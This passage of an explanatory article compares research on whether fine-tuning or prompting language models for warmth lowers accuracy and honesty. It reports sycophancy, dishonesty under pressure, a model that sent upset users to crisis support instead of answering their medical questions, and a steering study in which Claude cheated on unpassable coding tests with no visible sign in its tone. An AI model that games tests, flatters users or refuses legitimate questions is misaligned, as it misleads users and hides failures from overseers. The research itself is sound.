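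This is strong evidence that the conversations themselves weren't the cause, at least in larger models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train the cold version with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the weights. Cold replies also get to the answer sooner, which may itself help on a test of facts.

Other checks ruled out simpler explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on grade-school math, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem in the other four models.

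### The same data with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues responded in October 2026 with a different control. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions of it. One kept the original replies, one used the warm rewriting instructions from the earlier study, and one matched the tone to the topic. They trained three small models on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

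The table averages the three models' scores. The last row is the share of 125 prompts on which a model stayed honest under pressure to promote a falsehood, such as a request for an article claiming the 1969 moon landing was a hoax.

| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
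| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Grade-school math | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and more in math. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training material and the tasks it is used for afterwards. The training material was long, varied chats, while the tests were mostly single questions with definite answers.

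The models differed in ways the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more with the warm replies than with the original ones, close to the 4.9-point rise in errors in the *Nature* study, but DeepSeek did 9 points better with the warm replies. TriviaQA also required an exact match here, so a warm model might have lost points for phrasing a correct answer differently.

### Tone matched to the task

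If the mismatch is the problem, better-matched training data should reduce it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of the datasets they used for testing, and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was entirely warm, while the other was 40 percent direct (for math, logic and law), 29 percent professional (for medicine and safety), 17 percent warm (for emotional support) and 15 percent firm (for mistaken users).

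Most of the losses disappeared. Even with uniformly warm replies, no model's score on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA fell by more than 3 points. This is the best evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. However, the models had been trained on the same kinds of questions as the tests, and a developer can't train an assistant on every kind of question users might ask.

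Honesty under pressure tells against the title:

| Model | Before training | All replies warm | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and matching the tone to the task did better in each. The test had only 125 prompts, so Qwen's 9-point fall amounts to about 11 prompts and could be chance, but Llama's 23-point fall is hard to dismiss as chance.

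The cause is uncertain because Shi and colleagues didn't train on a plain-toned version of this dataset, so some of the fall could have come from the training itself. GPT-4o also wrote the warm and firm replies separately, and the firm ones probably correct mistaken users more plainly. The models may have learned honesty from those corrections rather than the tone. In the larger dataset, warm replies had produced higher honesty scores than the original replies, so the effect depends heavily on what else is in the training data.

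### Changing tone with a prompt or a reward

Prompts are a useful test because they don't change the weights, so a model can't lose anything it learned in training. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows four of the Llama results, for which GPT-4o rated empathy from 1 to 5.

| System prompt | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Honesty under pressure | Empathy |
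|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 74% | 55% | 50% | 3.5 |
| Warm like a closest friend | 58% | 43% | 38% | 4.7 |
| Warm only on emotional topics | 80% | 62% | 57% | 3.6 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 80% | 59% | 85% | 3.8 |

Llama scored 16 points lower on TruthfulQA and 12 lower on MedQA when given the friend prompt. Distribution shift from fine-tuning can't explain these drops, so warm instructions alone must sometimes reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also found drops with prompts, though they were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. The largest, 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, occurred when users stated false beliefs.

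The effects of warmer prompts vary by model and task. As Shi's prompts got warmer, GPT-4o-mini's math score fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 percent, but the friend prompt raised Llama's from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the model organize its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini also became more honest under pressure with warmer prompts. Telling a model when to be warm protected accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini showed less empathy in counseling answers with the prompt that limited warmth to emotional topics than with the prompt that banned emotional language.

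The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for empathy as judged by another model. Its empathy score rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points and most other scores barely changed. The reward included a rating for accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to check against. This was a single training run without a comparison run, so it is open to the objection that Shi and colleagues raise against the *Nature* study.

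### Factual questions wrapped in emotion

Shi and colleagues created EmoFact to test how models handle questions from emotional users. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions, making 13,312 new versions. For example, a math problem about typing speed might end with the user saying they are drowning in despair. They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the two versions of each trained on task-matched data.

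An emotional sentence made all six models more honest under pressure, by 5 to 24 points, but five of the six did worse on medical reasoning. The original Llama's score fell from 43 to 29 percent, and to 17 percent when the emotional sentence came after the question. It sometimes referred users who were upset about a medical problem to crisis support instead of answering their question. With a cheerful sentence, every model had its lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe replies.

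EmoFact provides little evidence that warm training makes a model's scores drop more when users are emotional. User emotion lowered the uniformly warm models' average score on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by about 2 points and the original models' by about 1. With around 200 questions per test, that difference is too small to support a conclusion.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share a source of conversations and a set of warm rewriting instructions, but little else:

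| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models they fine-tuned | Five, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o | Three, with about 8 billion weights each |
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Control | Cold rewritten replies | Original replies |
| Format of the fact tests | Free text | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |
| Sycophancy test | False factual claims | Opinions |
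| False belief combined with emotion | Yes | No |

Using cold replies tests whether the direction of the style change matters, while using the original replies tests whether training does harm without any rewriting. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the cold control. Their warm and original replies differ in more than warmth, because a model rewrote only the warm ones. If the rewriting tidied up old ChatGPT answers, that could have offset harm caused by the warmth. Neutral rewrites by the same model, instructed to keep the tone, would separate these effects, but neither team trained on them.

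Model size may explain much of the difference in results. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning, and larger ones mainly after training for warmth. Ibrahim's team ran the cold control only on the three largest models, and Shi's team trained only small ones, so no model has been tested with both controls. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies, was also the only one that lost general knowledge after warm training in the *Nature* study.

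The amount of training also matters, because heavier training gives a model more opportunity to forget things, whatever tone it is being taught. If each conversation counts as one example, Shi's models went through about 500 updates and Ibrahim's about 200. Shi's learning rate was also twice the one Ibrahim's team used for its open models.

The tests differ in a way that could hide sycophancy. A model picking an answer from a list has little room to soften a correction or go along with the user. Shi's sycophancy test gave the model a user's profile and opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked it to choose an answer. Before any training, the three models already chose the user's answer 94 to 96 percent of the time, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

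Agreeing with opinions may also be distinct from agreeing with false facts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) steered the two separately. In Gemma-3-12B, they had nearly the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for opinions could change sycophancy about opinions by 59 points, but the direction for facts changed it by only 19. A test of opinions is therefore weak evidence of whether a warm Llama will agree with a false fact, such as London being the capital of France.

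On balance, the *Nature* study provides the stronger evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, particularly for sad or mistaken users. Shi and colleagues show that the size of the loss depends on the training data and that some of the loss in small models is unrelated to tone. Neither team tested a current frontier model. The most capable model in either study was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and companies now train assistants much more elaborately than with a single round of fine-tuning.

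### Examples of warm disagreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, as skilled therapists do. Cheung and Yang tried something similar, although they measured safety more than factual accuracy. They used the same warm rewriting method on four small models and found that it made two of them easier to talk into harmful answers.

In their alternative, GPT-4o rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and skeptical and the assistant's replies to be warm and de-escalating. After training, all four models were safer and sounded warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages improved safety but didn't make the models warmer. A model that sees warmth only alongside agreeable users may learn to associate the two, and conversations with difficult users give it examples of staying friendly without giving in.

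The examples are less impressive than the scores. The model trained on ordinary warm replies listed methods when asked how to torture someone, and promised to be there for the user "every step of the way." The improved model apologized and said it wasn't sure what the user meant. That reply avoids harm but is evasive. One of the two safety tests counted any reply with typical refusal wording as safe. All four models also lost a little accuracy on a knowledge test.

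Other studies suggest that example replies can teach agreement even when nobody is training for warmth. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Before they became assistants, the models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but afterwards all of them sometimes did. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the share of SmolLM3's replies to open-ended questions that validated the user rose from 19 to 81 percent during supervised fine-tuning and was 74 percent after preference training. Developers therefore need to check whether their example replies, as well as the ratings they collect later, encourage agreement with users.

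### Whether models represent warmth and agreement separately

If a model represents warmth and agreement as separate directions in its activity, a developer should be able to change one without changing the other. Replies can combine the two in any proportion. In Chi's data, how soothing a reply was barely predicted whether it endorsed the user's story.

The clearest evidence that tone can be separated from content concerns praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic and simple facts that the models could demonstrably answer correctly. A user might claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model could agree or correct them, with or without calling them brilliant. The paper compared directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

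In the model's early layers, the representations of agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had a similarity of about 0.99, which fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Steering one behavior usually had little effect on the others, and the pattern held in several models. But these results may not apply to warmth, because praise such as "You are brilliant" isn't the same as warmth, and a wrong subtraction has much less emotional pull than a wrong belief about one's marriage.

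Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested warmth itself in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, mainly on Llama 2 7B, an old, small model. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer when given two to choose from.

| Steering | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
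| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, with the usual method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after removing the directions' overlap | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Pushing the model toward warmth didn't increase sycophancy, but warmth rose by only 4.5 points and sycophancy was already high. Reducing sycophancy made the model much colder, as would happen if the directions for the two traits overlap. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, for instance, each step away from sycophancy is also 0.6 of a step away from warmth. Removing the overlap recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still colder than at the start.

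A developer may not be able to change two behaviors separately even when a model represents them separately. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the steering direction that reduced sycophancy in Llama-3-8B also reduced agreement with facts, even though the model represented the two in different regions. Similarly, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) made models more empathetic in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, but steering one component of empathy also shifted the others.

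In the evidence most relevant to tone, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards kinder emotions made it more sycophantic. Increasing "angry," "afraid" or "desperate" activity made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. Kindness and agreement were therefore linked in a much more capable model than those in the other steering studies.

The link looks looser in the examples than in the scores. One user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was most active while Claude acknowledged that the user found comfort in the pattern, and less active once it explained that brains are good at finding patterns. The researchers call the acknowledgment sycophantic, but it validates a feeling without accepting that the grandfather was there.

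Subtracting "loving" from the reply about the prophetic paintings also left its substance mostly intact. Claude still attributed the apparent prophecies to coincidence and memory and suggested painting something specific and dating it, but it left out the default reply's concern for the user's fear. In this one case, adding warmth changed the claims more than removing it did.

Emotion vectors can also change what a model does without changing how it sounds. The researchers gave Claude coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Moving the "desperate" vector from a negative to a positive setting raised its rate of cheating from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. In one example with the vector turned up, the text showed no clear sign of desperation, so a developer monitoring only the model's tone would have had no clear warning of the cheating.

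### What readers infer from tone

Even if training left every claim intact, a new tone could change what readers believe. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, with signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. By that definition, warmth affects what readers infer about the speaker, and people who trust a speaker more are likely to believe more of what it says. Readers may also draw conclusions about the facts from tone, as women judged identical mammogram results to be more serious when the doctor seemed worried.

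Greater trust in a warm assistant could make an accuracy loss worse. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and readers believe 60 percent of those, leaving them with 12 false beliefs. If a warm version gets 27 wrong and readers believe 70 percent of those, they end up with about 19. Errors rise by 35 percent, but false beliefs rise by 58 percent. The belief rates here are invented. Greater trust would also help when the answer is right, particularly if it is a correction the user doesn't want to hear.

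None of these studies measured what readers inferred, but researchers could do so using material from Ogasawara's team. The team had models answer 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the claims, the certainty, the recommendation and any disagreement the same. Researchers could show each reader one version and ask how likely the answer is to be correct and how serious the problem is. They would have to adjust for length, because word count still partly predicted the level of warmth. If readers of the warm versions were more confident or less worried, a developer could have the assistant state its certainty and the seriousness of the problem outright, then repeat the experiment to see whether the difference disappeared.
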